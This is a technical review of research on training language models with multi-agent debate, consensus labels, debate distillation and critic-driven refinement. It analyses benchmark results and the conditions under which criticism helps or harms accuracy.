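Both teams let the trained models debate again and trained on the results. With MACA, the average score for a model answering alone, across four models and two tests, rose from 37.3% to 51.0% after the first iteration, then to 51.4% and 51.8% after the next two.

*Debate, Train, Evolve* did worse in a second round of training, which its appendix reports for four models on GSM8K and GSM-Plus. The best second-round run scored below the first round in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and tied it in the other. Lowering the sampling temperature made the drop smaller by keeping the model closer to its previous version.

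Debate accuracy also fell on GSM-Plus, the harder test. After one round of training, three copies of Qwen-7B reached up to 77.8% by debating. After two rounds, they reached at most 70.5%, below the untrained copies' 74.2%. The 1.5B and 3B models showed the same pattern. A third round on questions of this kind would probably have started with worse labels than the first.

### When the majority is wrong

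The main objection to both systems is that agreement is not evidence of truth when the agents share a mistake. One of MACA's debates illustrates this. A couple's flight leaves at 8 pm, they should check in two hours early, and they need an hour to drive and park, so they must leave home by 5 pm.

| Clone | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 pm, after adding the travel time to the 6 pm check-in | 9 pm, after adopting clone 2's method |
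| 2 | 9 pm, after adding the travel time to the departure time | 9 pm |
| 3 | 5 pm | 5 pm, noting that the others added when they should have worked backwards |

The consensus label is 9 pm, an hour after the plane has left. Imitation trains the model on the two wrong solutions, and GRPO rewards new responses that reach 9 pm. DPO builds two pairs, each preferring a wrong solution to clone 3's, so the model learns to avoid the only text that identifies the error. If training succeeds, all three clones answer 9 pm next time. Measured self-consistency then rises although the answer is still wrong, and there is no disagreement left from which to build new pairs.

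Wrong or arbitrary labels are common. In Samanta and colleagues' sample of 742 problems, 68.0% of majority responses were correct, but so were 28.1% of the minority responses, which MACA teaches a model to avoid. With the untrained Qwen-2B on GSM8K, all three final answers differed on 45.6% of questions, which left the label to chance.

Debate does not reliably improve a model's answers. When three copies of Llama-3B debated the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with the Reflect-Critique-Refine prompt, Srivastava and colleagues counted 317 switches from a wrong answer to a right one and 265 from right to wrong. The debate's final accuracy was almost the same as a single copy's. With a 0.5B model, switches to wrong answers outnumbered switches to right ones.

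Neither system collapsed on questions where most labels were right. Later studies tested harder conditions, using votes among independent samples instead of debates. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply as questions get harder. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5B Qwen model on problems from AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students, where almost every label was wrong. The model's answers steadily converged until nearly all agreed, and its accuracy fell to zero.

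Wilson and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the number of wrong labels matters less than it might seem. All questions train the same weights, so a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels do harm when they push the weights in the same direction across many questions. In the five models they measured, the errors had no common direction, and updates from majority labels agreed with updates from true answers as closely as two sets of true-answer updates agreed with each other. This could explain MACA's results with consensus labels, but training on true answers still gave better results in Wilson and Huang's experiments.

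Their condition also suggests that systematic mistakes are more worrying than random ones. Random slips in arithmetic should largely cancel out, but a model that habitually adds times when it should subtract them makes the same kind of error on many questions. Nobody appears to have measured whether debate makes errors more alike in this way.

A developer can also use fewer of the doubtful labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong labels as the main cause of collapse and uses a small annotation budget to label the questions where a true answer would change the training signal most. Correcting those labels prevented collapse where other ways of choosing questions did not. Dropping the remaining majority labels and training only on the corrected questions also produced strong gains.

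The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) does not need known correct answers. The paper points out that standard GRPO gives weak majorities extra influence. If a fraction $f$ of the responses match the label and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each match gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. That weight is 1.73 when two of eight responses match and 0.58 when six do. The method therefore rewards an answer only if it is clearly more common than the others. Even a mild version of this rule would discard the labels that MACA takes from three different answers.

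## Teaching one small model from a debate of larger ones: AgentArk

MACA and *Debate, Train, Evolve* train small models on their own agreement, so a shared mistake can become a training target. A developer with a larger model and an answer key can avoid much of that risk. The larger model (the teacher) debates with itself, a checker discards the wrong answers, and a smaller model (the student) trains on what remains. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, posted in February 2026 and revised in November) tested this kind of distillation on a large scale. The teachers were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the students had 0.6 to 8 billion. All are far weaker than the best current models.

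### From debate to training text

1. Five agents running on the same teacher answer a question independently.
2. For up to two more rounds, each agent reads the others' reasoning, looks for errors and overlooked details, and revises its answer. A further agent summarises the final answer.
3. A separate 72-billion-parameter model compares each agent's final answer with the known correct one.
4. The same model picks out correct solutions that take different routes, for example by breaking the problem down in another order. A question with fewer than two correct agents drops out of this step.

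Luo and colleagues prefer traces in which an agent corrected itself, because the student should learn to check its own work. The checker in step 3 does not evaluate the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake can still pass.

The questions come from GSM8K, MATH, MetaMathQA (an augmented mathematics set) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). Luo and colleagues count about 342,000 questions and 2 million correct traces. These totals may describe the data before the filter removed wrong answers, because they include all 7,473 GSM8K training questions and six traces for every question, whichever teacher wrote them. Filtering should leave fewer traces for hard questions than for easy ones.

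In one example from Luo and colleagues, Cindy has 5 green eggs, twice as many blue, one fewer pink than blue, and a third as many yellow as pink. The untrained model correctly gets a total of 27, then gives 24 as the answer and keeps rechecking its sum without settling. The trained model works through the four colours and answers 27. All five debating agents had also reached 27 straight away, so this debate contained no error to correct.

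### Three ways to train the student

The simplest method fine-tunes the student on one reasoning trace and the final answer. A variant uses several distinct correct solutions to each question. The most elaborate method, process-aware distillation, trains a process reward model, which scores reasoning steps, and then uses its scores for reinforcement learning.

A check of the final answer gives a long solution a single mark. A step-scoring model instead rates individual steps, so it can favour a solution for sound intermediate work. It learns by comparison. Each example has one step that fits the debate's consensus and several steps from other agents' traces, and the loss is

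$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau} + \sum e^{s^{-}/\tau}}$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the score of the preferred step and each $s^{-}$ is the score of another step, all mapped to between 0 and 1. $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between the scores. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and the preferred step scores 0.8 against 0.5 and 0.4 for two others, the loss is 0.07. If the preferred step instead scores 0.5 and the others 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is 3.1, and training pushes the preferred step's score up and the others down. With only one other step, the formula has the same form as the DPO loss.

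The student then trains with GRPO, using these scores as rewards. Because the step scorer learns which steps resemble the consensus rather than which steps are correct, it could learn to give low scores to sound steps from unusual solutions.

### What the 4.8% gain consists of

In 120 experiments, Luo and colleagues report an average gain of 4.8% over a single untrained agent, which left accuracy slightly below that of a full debate. Gains averaged 4 to 6%, with a maximum of 30%, when the training and test questions came from the same domain. When the domains differed, gains averaged 1 to 3%, with a maximum of 7%.

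From the printed scores, the 4.8% appears to be a relative gain and to cover only step scoring. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, students trained with step scores averaged 2.5 percentage points above their untrained versions. Dividing each gain by the corresponding untrained score gives an average of 4.8%. The table averages the scores for that teacher over five students, four training sets and two tests, GSM8K and MedMCQA.

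| Training method | Average gain (points) | Same, without Gemma-7B on GSM8K | Scores below the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reasoning trace | 1.1 | 0.1 | 13 of 40 |
| Several solutions | 2.3 | 0.9 | 16 of 40 |
| Step scoring | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0 of 40 |

Step scoring is the most dependable method, since it never left a student worse off with this teacher. But more than 60% of the total gain comes from one student on one test, Gemma-7B on GSM8K. Without that result, the average gain over all three methods falls from 1.9 points to 0.8. A single GSM8K score has a sampling error of about one point.

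Gemma-7B also probably didn't learn much mathematics from step scoring. Its GSM8K score rose from 51.1% to 63.1% after training on GSM8K, and to 63.4% after training on medical questions. It may have learned something more general, such as how to set out a solution and finish it, which would explain both results. The choice of training set mattered much more with the two fine-tuning methods. For example, Gemma-7B trained on several solutions scored 58.2% after the medical set and 73.8% after MetaMathQA.

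Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned each student on correct answers alone, with no reasoning. On the medical test, three of the five students did better with this training than with training on debates. The next table gives MedMCQA accuracy in percent after training on MedMCQA.

| Student | Untrained | Answers only | Best of the three debate methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.7 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
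| Llama3-8B | 56.9 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 49.3 | 57.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.3 | 49.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.2 | 38.9 | 34.4 |

Training on GSM8K answers alone lowered GSM8K accuracy from 75.3% to 63.6% for Llama3-8B and from 88.2% to 81.4% for Qwen3-8B, presumably because the students learned to skip their working. So a student needs worked solutions for problems that take several steps, but this comparison doesn't test whether those solutions have to come from a debate.

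Luo and colleagues list their focus on debate as a limitation, though they did vary the teachers. Qwen3-8B gained little from debates between copies of itself. After training on GSM8K, its score on that benchmark rose from 88.2% to 88.4% with step scoring and fell by one to two points with the other two methods. Making the debate more varied did not obviously help. With five different models as teachers, Qwen3-1.7B gained about half a point and Gemma-7B gained 1.9 to 2.7 points.

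### More agents for larger students

Most of the experiments used five agents. Luo and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B debates with 10 and 20 agents, and trained an 8B and a 0.6B student on the results. The 8B student improved with each increase, though by less each time. The 0.6B student gained nothing beyond five agents and sometimes got worse. The researchers attribute this to limited capacity, because more agents write longer and more varied solutions, which a very small model cannot absorb. Twenty agents also write four times as much text as five, so the 8B student's gain may come mostly from having more solutions to learn from rather than from the larger debate.

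*MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit with a different method. The student attempts a task, and two teachers debate the same task. The teachers then reread the student's attempt with the debate in their prompts, and the student learns from the probabilities they assign to each token. With 14B and 8B teachers, a 4B student gained 6.9 points over its untrained version, and a 1.7B student gained 5.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller student gained less because its attempts were too far from anything the teachers would write. They also found that two rounds of debate worked better than three, because three made the teachers' prompts too long.

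In Luo and colleagues' ablation, replacing a 0.6B step scorer with an 8B one changed average accuracy by at most 0.14 points, for either student and on either test. This doesn't support their conclusion, on the *AgentArk* project page, that the scorer's capacity matters more than the student's.

### More data or better data

Luo and colleagues varied the amount of training data for the 0.6B student. Results from the two fine-tuning methods fluctuated. Moderate amounts of data sometimes helped, but larger amounts often brought no further gain or did harm. Results from step scoring stayed steady. The researchers conclude that the quality of the reasoning limits small students more than the volume of data does.

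The scores by training set complicate that conclusion. The table gives the 0.6B student's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 41.9% before training.

| Training set | Questions in the set | One trace | Several solutions | Step scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 38.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |
| MetaMathQA | 151,000 | 48.1 | 53.4 | 42.5 |
| MedMCQA | 183,000 | 38.5 | 40.9 | 42.5 |

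Step scoring gives steady results here because it hardly changes the student. Fine-tuning on several solutions from MetaMathQA, a very large set of mathematics problems, gives by far the best result, while the still larger medical set does not improve arithmetic. A large amount of relevant data worked best for this student, so following the advice to prefer quality over quantity would have led to a worse choice.

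*Overtaught, Underlearned* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for selecting data, from a test that kept the debates fixed. The researchers used existing debates between GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard on 1,000 questions from each of four tasks. They grouped correct solutions that had arisen in the same way, for instance as corrections of an earlier error, and compared their wording using the student model's own word representations. By this measure, about 40% of the correct solutions repeated a lesson the student would get anyway. Yet students trained on everything missed 14 to 22% of the training questions for which they had seen a correct solution.

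Keeping one representative from each group removed 35 to 53% of the training examples. A Mistral-7B student trained on the rest averaged 69.4% on new questions, compared with 68.7% when trained on all the solutions. The student then answered the training questions alone and wrote new explanations, partly for questions it missed and partly from solutions that the representatives covered poorly. Training on only 125 to 309 of these explanations per task raised its average to 74.3%. Replaying the original solutions instead gave 69.9%, so most of the gain came from the student's rewriting.

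However, the extra lessons were meant to fix the training questions that the students missed, and the share of missed questions fell only from 14.8% to 14.3%. Accuracy on new questions rose by almost five points, and the students used fewer tokens per correct answer. As with Gemma-7B, part of the gain may come from better habits in writing answers. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, and a stronger student might gain less.

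### Hours of training

Luo and colleagues give approximate training times for an 8B student on H100 chips.

| Method | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reasoning trace | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Several solutions | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Step scoring | 8 | 20 | 160 |

Step scoring takes 20 hours, with 8 spent training the scorer and 12 on reinforcement learning. This is 20 times the compute of fine-tuning on several solutions, and the average gain is 0.2 points higher and much more reliable. A developer with a test set could instead run the fine-tuning method on several training sets and keep the best student.

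The table leaves out the debates, which all three methods share. Five agents answering 342,000 questions over three rounds would write up to 5.1 million responses, before the 72B model checks any of them. The student later uses less compute per answer, but whether that saving makes up for the compute spent on the debates depends on how often people use it.

### Debates that include the student

AgentArk's students never take part in the debates they learn from, so the data contains no feedback on their mistakes. In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (Zhou, Huang and Liao, 2025), the student, Mistral-7B, debated GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds. After each round, a program compared every answer with the known one. An agent with a wrong answer then saw the correct one and wrote down where it had gone wrong, and the agents with right answers commented on its errors.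 All of this text went into the prompts for the next round.

In one debate, the agents look for the greatest common divisor of 128, 144 and 480, which is 16. Mistral's solution names Euclid's method of repeated division but then switches to prime factors, gets them wrong and arrives at 36. Its reflection attributes the error to the use of prime factors, which would have worked. A teacher's comment is more useful because it lists the wrong factorisations and gives the correct ones, starting with $128 = 2^7$.

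The debates become what Zhou, Huang and Liao call preference trees:

- The root is a prompt with the question and, after the first round, the previous answers, reflections and comments.
- One branch is a correct response to that prompt.
- The other branch is an incorrect response to the same prompt.

Each tree is in effect a preference pair with the earlier discussion attached, and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss with a longer prompt. One debate can yield several trees, so 1,000 debates on MATH problems gave 7,744. The student first fine-tunes on correct responses to the question alone, then trains on the trees.

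The first three columns of results come from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten choices per question. Scores are percentages.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Computer science | Physics | Biology | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 18.5 | 49.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5's solutions only | 30.7 | 30.8 | 62.8 | 16.6 | 35.2 |
| MAGDi | 22.9 | 20.0 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 27.2 |
| Debate, fine-tuning only | 32.7 | 29.2 | 64.4 | 17.6 | 36.0 |
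| Debate, with preference trees | 33.2 | 34.8 | 67.4 | 17.3 | 38.2 |

Copying Claude's solutions accounts for 11.2 of the full method's 14.2-point gain. Fine-tuning on the debates adds 0.8 points, and the trees add another 2.2, mostly in physics, where the test has 325 questions. Nobody trained a student on preference pairs built from a single teacher, so that last gain could come from seeing wrong answers, whether or not a debate produced them.

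MAGDi, a 2024 method that learns from both right and wrong answers in a debate, does surprisingly badly in this table. It scored slightly higher than plain fine-tuning on all correct solutions in Zhou, Wang and colleagues' tests, so its weakness here may be specific to the setup. Aluru, Malik and Patankar (2025) report that a 6B student trained with its successor, *SMAGDi*, kept 88% of the accuracy of a five-agent debate, but a version that Zhou, Wang and colleagues adapted to their data fell well below plain fine-tuning.

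The comments on errors seem to help the student revise. The trained Mistral-7B's physics score rose from 34.8% to 36.9% when it reviewed its first answers. After the same review, versions trained without the teachers' comments scored 32.3%, and those trained without comments or reflections scored 31.4%. These versions were scored only after the review, so the comments may have improved the first answers, the revisions or both.

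Llama-3.1-8B, a stronger student, gained less on mathematics, rising from 45.8% to 48.0% on MATH. In physics it rose from 39.4% to 46.5%, still far behind the teachers, which scored 75 to 78% working alone. But the trained Mistral-7B used far fewer tokens than a debate, averaging 529 on an MMLU-Pro question compared with 16,770.

MAD-OPD includes the control that is missing here, two teachers that supervise the student without debating. In all six combinations of teachers and student, debate raised the average score on coding and tool-use tasks by 1.6 to 3.4 points over this control, and by 1.8 to 2.9 points over the stronger teacher alone. Without debate, adding the second teacher often made no difference or lowered the score. Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by its benchmark performance, which probably inflates the scores of every trained model. The consistent advantage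 is still good evidence that teachers can supervise a student better after reading each other's arguments, although this reading takes extra compute that the simpler versions were not given.

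## When a critic makes data worse: a 2026 study of data cleaning

An agent that has written a correct answer can replace it with a wrong one when another agent objects. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, measured when criticism helps and when it does damage. Their agents at Meta cleaned tables of data, not chat responses, and nobody trained a model on the results. But the agents followed the same procedure as many refinement pipelines, in which one agent writes, another objects, and the first revises. Damage is also easier to count in tables, because a program can compare the output with a known correct version.

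### The design

One agent, the generator, reads a table and proposes an output, such as a list of wrong cells. A second agent, the critic, checks each item against the table and asks the generator to keep, drop or revise it. This continues for up to three rounds. Unlike the critics in multiagent finetuning, this critic only comments. The study used three benchmarks:

- Error detection has 100 tables of US government data with planted errors, and the agents must list the wrong cells. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of listed cells that really are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong cells that the list includes).
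- Workflow generation gives the agents a small table, typically 15 rows by 8 columns, and a purpose such as standardising dates. They write a sequence of cleaning operations. The main score is the share of operations that name a column the table actually has.
- A set of 200 questions covers four further tasks, including filling in missing values and deciding whether two records describe the same thing.

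The models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1, all of which are now behind the best current models.

### Better detection, worse workflows

| Model | Error detection, alone | Error detection, with critic | Workflows, alone | Workflows, with critic | Tokens per workflow, relative to working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.191 | 0.465 | 0.871 | 0.855 | 4.3 times |
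| Gemini | 0.078 | 0.388 | 0.796 | 0.667 | 4.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.150 | 0.226 | 0.912 | 0.785 | 5.1 times |
| DeepSeek | 0.145 | 0.219 | 0.800 | 0.645 | 7.3 times |

With a critic, Claude did better on 80 of the 100 detection tables. Parmar and colleagues credit the critic with removing false alarms, which fits the rise in precision from 0.279 to 0.685. But recall also rose, from 0.172 to 0.441. Removing items from a list can't raise recall, so the debate must also have found errors that the first pass missed.

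Gemini's gain from debate was mostly due to formatting. Working alone, it scored zero on 87 tables because the program could not read its output. With stricter formatting instructions, it reached 0.374 alone, and the advantage of debate shrank to about one point. Parmar and colleagues report this check only for Gemini.

The losses on workflows, from 1.6 to 15.5 points, are less certain because, with 50 tasks per model and 20 for Gemini, none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The workflow score is also a narrow measure. When a program ran Claude's workflows, 89.4% of cells matched the clean table without a critic and 89.9% with one, so the debate did not make the cleaned tables measurably worse. The number of workflows with a perfect score rose from 22 to 28, while two scored zero. The study has no cell-by-cell results for the other three models.

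Debate helped with some tasks that involve writing something new and harmed others. It raised Claude's F1 from 0.206 to 0.467 when Claude had to supply a correct value for each wrong cell, but lowered its accuracy from 92% to 77% when Claude had to give one overall summary of a table. Parmar and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic can check each item separately against the table. The critic can't do this for a missing value, because the right value is not in the table. On 50 questions about missing values, debate changed seven right answers to wrong ones and corrected only one wrong answer.

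### The debate benefit condition

Parmar and colleagues turn this explanation into a condition for when debate helps. It uses three probabilities:

- $p_g$ is the probability that an item from the generator is right before the debate.
- $p_c$ is the probability that the critic judges an item correctly, whether the item is right or wrong.
- $p_r$ is the probability that the generator finds a right replacement after the critic has correctly rejected an item.

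If the generator follows the critic, each item has one of four fates.

| Item before | Critic's verdict | Item after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | Right | $p_g\,p_c$ |
| Right | Reject | Wrong | $p_g\,(1-p_c)$ |
| Wrong | Reject | Right, if the repair succeeds | $(1-p_g)\,p_c\,p_r$ |
| Wrong | Accept | Wrong | $(1-p_g)(1-p_c)$ |

Only the two middle rows can change accuracy. Debate therefore helps when it rescues more items than it spoils:

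$$(1-p_g)\,p_c\,p_r > p_g\,(1-p_c)$$

Suppose the critic judges 80% of items correctly and half of the repairs succeed. If the generator starts with 60% of its items right, debate corrects 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 16% of all items and makes 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% wrong, a gain of 4 points. If the generator starts at 90%, the same critic corrects 4% and makes 18% wrong, a loss of 14 points. Debate breaks even at a starting accuracy of two thirds. To improve a generator that is already 90% right, the critic would have to judge about 95% of items correctly. A mediocre critic therefore does the most harm when the starting answers have been carefully selected.

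Parmar and colleagues also give a simpler rule, that debate helps when the critic is more accurate than the generator. This rule follows from the condition only if every repair succeeds. With the 80% critic above and a generator that is right 70% of the time, debate corrects 12% of items and spoils 14%.

If the generator follows a random subset of the criticisms, gains and losses shrink in the same proportion. It can turn a loss into a gain only by rejecting bad criticisms more often than good ones.

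### Generators that accept almost everything

Claude did very little of this sorting. In the transcripts of 50 workflow tasks, the generator accepted 95.3% of the criticisms. The critic, prompted to find errors, raised an average of 23.5 points per task. Of the operations the generator then added, 51.9% addressed problems that the table did not have. The workflows still covered about 79% of the columns that needed cleaning, but they also altered more columns that didn't, so the share of targeted columns that needed cleaning fell from 46% to 35%.

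Models give in to bad arguments on other tasks too. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Whenever a model was right, they showed it a model-written argument for a wrong option and asked again. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned the smallest share of its right answers, 17.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B the largest, 97.3%. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. When the prompt said that the model had written the argument earlier, the average share abandoned rose by 7.1 percentage points. The models ran with reasoning modes off, so they had little chance to work through the argument before answering.

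In debates, the risk is greatest when a correct agent is outnumbered. *SLMJury* (2026) had three copies of Qwen3-4B judge answers using the Reflect-Critique-Refine prompt, which Srivastava and colleagues designed to reduce copying. When the copies initially disagreed, the other agents' reasoning swayed the correct one in 35 to 40% of cases. Overall accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.0%. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) identifies excessive agreement between agents as a core failure of debate that can make it less accurate than a single agent.

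Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, point to weak repair instead. In their debates on mathematics and science questions, with models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents that changed their answer gave a wrong new answer 53 to 94% of the time, depending on the model and test. They report that fewer than 2% of the changes started from a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, fell from 42% to 33% on GSM8K during the debates, so it must have lost right answers. Some may have been replaced by responses that the scoring program could not read, which the count of changes leaves out.

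### Other prompts, votes and self-checks

Parmar and colleagues tried six critic prompts, ranging from aggressive to collaborative to minimal. All six lowered accuracy on missing values, by 1.5 to 10.5 points, and four of the six lowered the workflow score. The other two, a checklist and the minimal prompt, raised it by only about one point. All six improved error detection, by 12 to 27 points, although some of these comparisons used only 20 tables.

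The checklist required the critic to check that a value exists in the table. This check is useful for spotting errors, but when the critic applied it to missing values, it rejected 66.3% of valid answers.

A majority vote did not reproduce the gain in detection. With five independent samples from Claude, the vote scored 0.176, slightly below a single answer. The samples tended to miss the same cells, and the vote discarded errors that only one sample had found. But the vote used less than half the tokens of a debate, so the two methods were not compared at equal token use. Voting is also an odd choice for a model that misses most errors, and pooling everything the samples flagged might have worked better.

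An agent that checked its own work also scored lower than one that did no checking, 0.801 compared with 0.814. It wrote a workflow, tested it by running Python code on the table, and revised it without a separate critic. Parmar and colleagues argue that a model judges its own work no more accurately than it produces it. Under their condition, such a check leaves accuracy unchanged at best, and lowers it if any repairs fail.

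### A critic that runs code

The fix is to let the critic run code too. For instance, it can count how many entries in a column use each of two date formats, instead of only asserting that the column mixes them. In the strongest version, the generator also accepts only objections that cite specific evidence from the data. The table gives Claude's workflow scores.

| Procedure | Share of operations naming a real column |
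|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.814 |
| Single agent that checks its work with code | 0.801 |
| Debate, critic only reads the table | 0.743 |
| Debate, critic runs code | 0.817 |
| Debate, critic runs code and generator requires evidence | 0.867 |

The final version beat the single agent by 5.3 points, a statistically significant gain on 84 tasks. The loss with the reading critic was also significant, so this experiment is stronger evidence than the first that the critic harms workflows. Qwen3's score recovered similarly when its critic ran code, rising from 0.793 to 0.930, compared with 0.907 alone. Qwen3 already accepted only about 60% of criticisms, and nobody tested it with the evidence rule.

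Parmar and colleagues describe the experiment as crossing two factors, a separate critic and access to tools, but the version with both also adds a third, the evidence rule. Without that rule, tools only raise the debate's performance to that of a single agent. The experiment did not test a reading critic with the evidence rule on the same tasks, or a self-checking agent that must cite evidence before it revises. In an earlier test with 50 tasks, the rule cut acceptance of a reading critic's comments from 95.3% to 60.3%. The best combination without code scored 2.7 points above a single agent, a difference that could be due to chance.

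The score provides only limited evidence of the repair's value. Without any critic, a few lines of code would catch most references to nonexistent columns by comparing each operation with the table's header. The study does not report whether the tables were cleaner after the repaired debate.

Work in other fields supports giving critics something to check against. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) used a critic that looks at the web page a program produces, and every model it tested wrote better code over repeated rounds of revision. When one of these models revised its code without this feedback, its score rose by only 1.5%. *Tool-MAD* (2026) let debaters search for new evidence as the argument developed, and its debaters checked facts more accurately than debate systems that couldn't do this.

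Training the critic is another option. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), reviewers that were prompted but not trained did worse than a single coder trained on test results. Training a critic together with the coder raised Qwen3-8B's average on six programming benchmarks 3.4 points above the single coder's.

### Testing the condition

Parmar and colleagues report that their condition correctly predicts the direction of the effect for all nine task types. They list ten tasks, but one showed practically no effect. For each task they estimate $p_g$ and $p_r$, but they only rate the critic's accuracy as high or low. Rearranging the condition gives the accuracy that the critic would need to break even:

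$$p_c = \frac{p_g}{p_g + p_r\,(1-p_g)}$$

| Task | $p_g$ | $p_r$ | Critic's rating | Critic accuracy needed | Observed change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors, main test | 0.19 | 1.0 | High | 19% | +27.4 |
| Repairing several cells | 0.21 | 0.5 | High | 35% | +26.1 |
| Locating one error | 0.67 | 1.0 | High | 67% | +0.2 |
| Detecting errors, 50 questions | 0.82 | 1.0 | High | 82% | +2.0 |
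| Matching records | 0.98 | 1.0 | High | 98% | +2.0 |
| Matching columns | 0.97 | 0.4 | Low | 99% | −1.1 |
| Writing workflows | 0.87 | 0.2 | Low | 97% | −1.6 |
| Summarising, several outputs | 0.54 | 0.2 | Low | 85% | −1.8 |
| Filling in missing values | 0.76 | 0.2 | Low | 94% | −12.0 |
| Summarising, one output | 0.92 | 0.2 | Low | 98% | −15.0 |

For the condition to hold, a "high" rating has to mean accuracy above 98% for matching records but only above 19% for the main detection test. If the record-matching critic were 90% accurate, the condition would predict a loss of 8 points. The observed result was a gain of 2 points, which is one question out of 50. Six of the ten changes are no larger than that, so their direction is weak evidence for or against the condition. Its real support comes from the four large effects, which fit it.

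Some of the inputs don't match their definitions either. The value of 0.19 for detection is an F1 score, not the share of items judged correctly. That share would be much higher, because most cells in these tables are clean and leaving a clean cell alone counts as a correct judgment. In a separate check, Parmar and colleagues estimate the critic's accuracy from the precision of the list after the debate, so their prediction relies on part of the result it is meant to predict.

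They also apply the condition to 19 published comparisons and find no case where it predicted a benefit that failed to appear. Here too they assigned the critics' ratings, and some repair rates look too high. They set $p_r$ near 1 for GSM8K, although a critic can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. In Nilayam and colleagues' GSM8K debates, only 6% of the small Llama model's changed answers were right.

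Another weakness is that $p_c$ stands for two errors, rejecting right items and accepting wrong ones. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models judge whether programs met their written requirements. On one benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs but rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, it accepted no faulty programs and rejected 73.2% of the correct ones.

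This difference changes the predictions. If a generator is right 60% of the time and repairs succeed half the time, averaging GPT-4o's two rates under the plain prompt gives an accuracy of 86% and a predicted gain of 8.6 points. Using the two rates separately gives a predicted gain of 3.8 points. Under the longer prompt, the separate rates predict a loss of 24 points. That prompt, which asks the critic to explain and correct, is close to the instructions critics get in refinement pipelines.

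An older formula keeps the errors apart and needs no ratings. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, studied models that review their own answers. If $a$ is the accuracy before review, $k$ the share of right answers that stay right and $f$ the share of wrong answers that become right, then

$$a_{\text{after}} = a\,k + (1-a)\,f$$

GPT-4 Turbo fixed 49.6% of its mistakes on a broad knowledge test and kept 88.4% of its right answers. Its accuracy still fell from 84.3% to 82.3%, because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones. Asking Llama3-8B to look for errors raised the average share of mistakes it fixed ($f$) over three tests from 29% to 49%, but lowered the share of right answers it kept ($k$) from 91% to 68%. These models are now very old, but a developer can measure both rates for a current model on any sample with known answers.

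*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the two rates as constant over repeated reviews. Under this assumption, accuracy approaches $f/(1-k+f)$ from any starting point. For GPT-4 Turbo on the knowledge test, that limit is 81%, so further reviews would have lowered its accuracy slightly more.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this accounting to groups of agents. They separate right answers that a minority already held from right answers that no agent had before the debate, and subtract the questions that a vote would have got right but the debate got wrong.

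Direct measurements of critics support the general idea. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, with or without a critic's opinion. In three of five pairs of models, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and its opinion raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge and made no difference.

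The judges in those two pairs also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own verification in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16 to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Their judges also only gave verdicts and did not rewrite anything.

### Refusing revisions to training answers

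The closest evidence on training data comes from *ADE* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which refined 10,000 answers to questions about school life and learning, which have no answer key. Critics describe an answer's weaknesses, and then one agent writes a cautious revision and another a bolder one. A selector picks the best of the three versions. A final gate keeps the original unless the new answer is clearly better, much as CoEvol's judge does. If it rejects the new answer, it sends the reason back to the writers.

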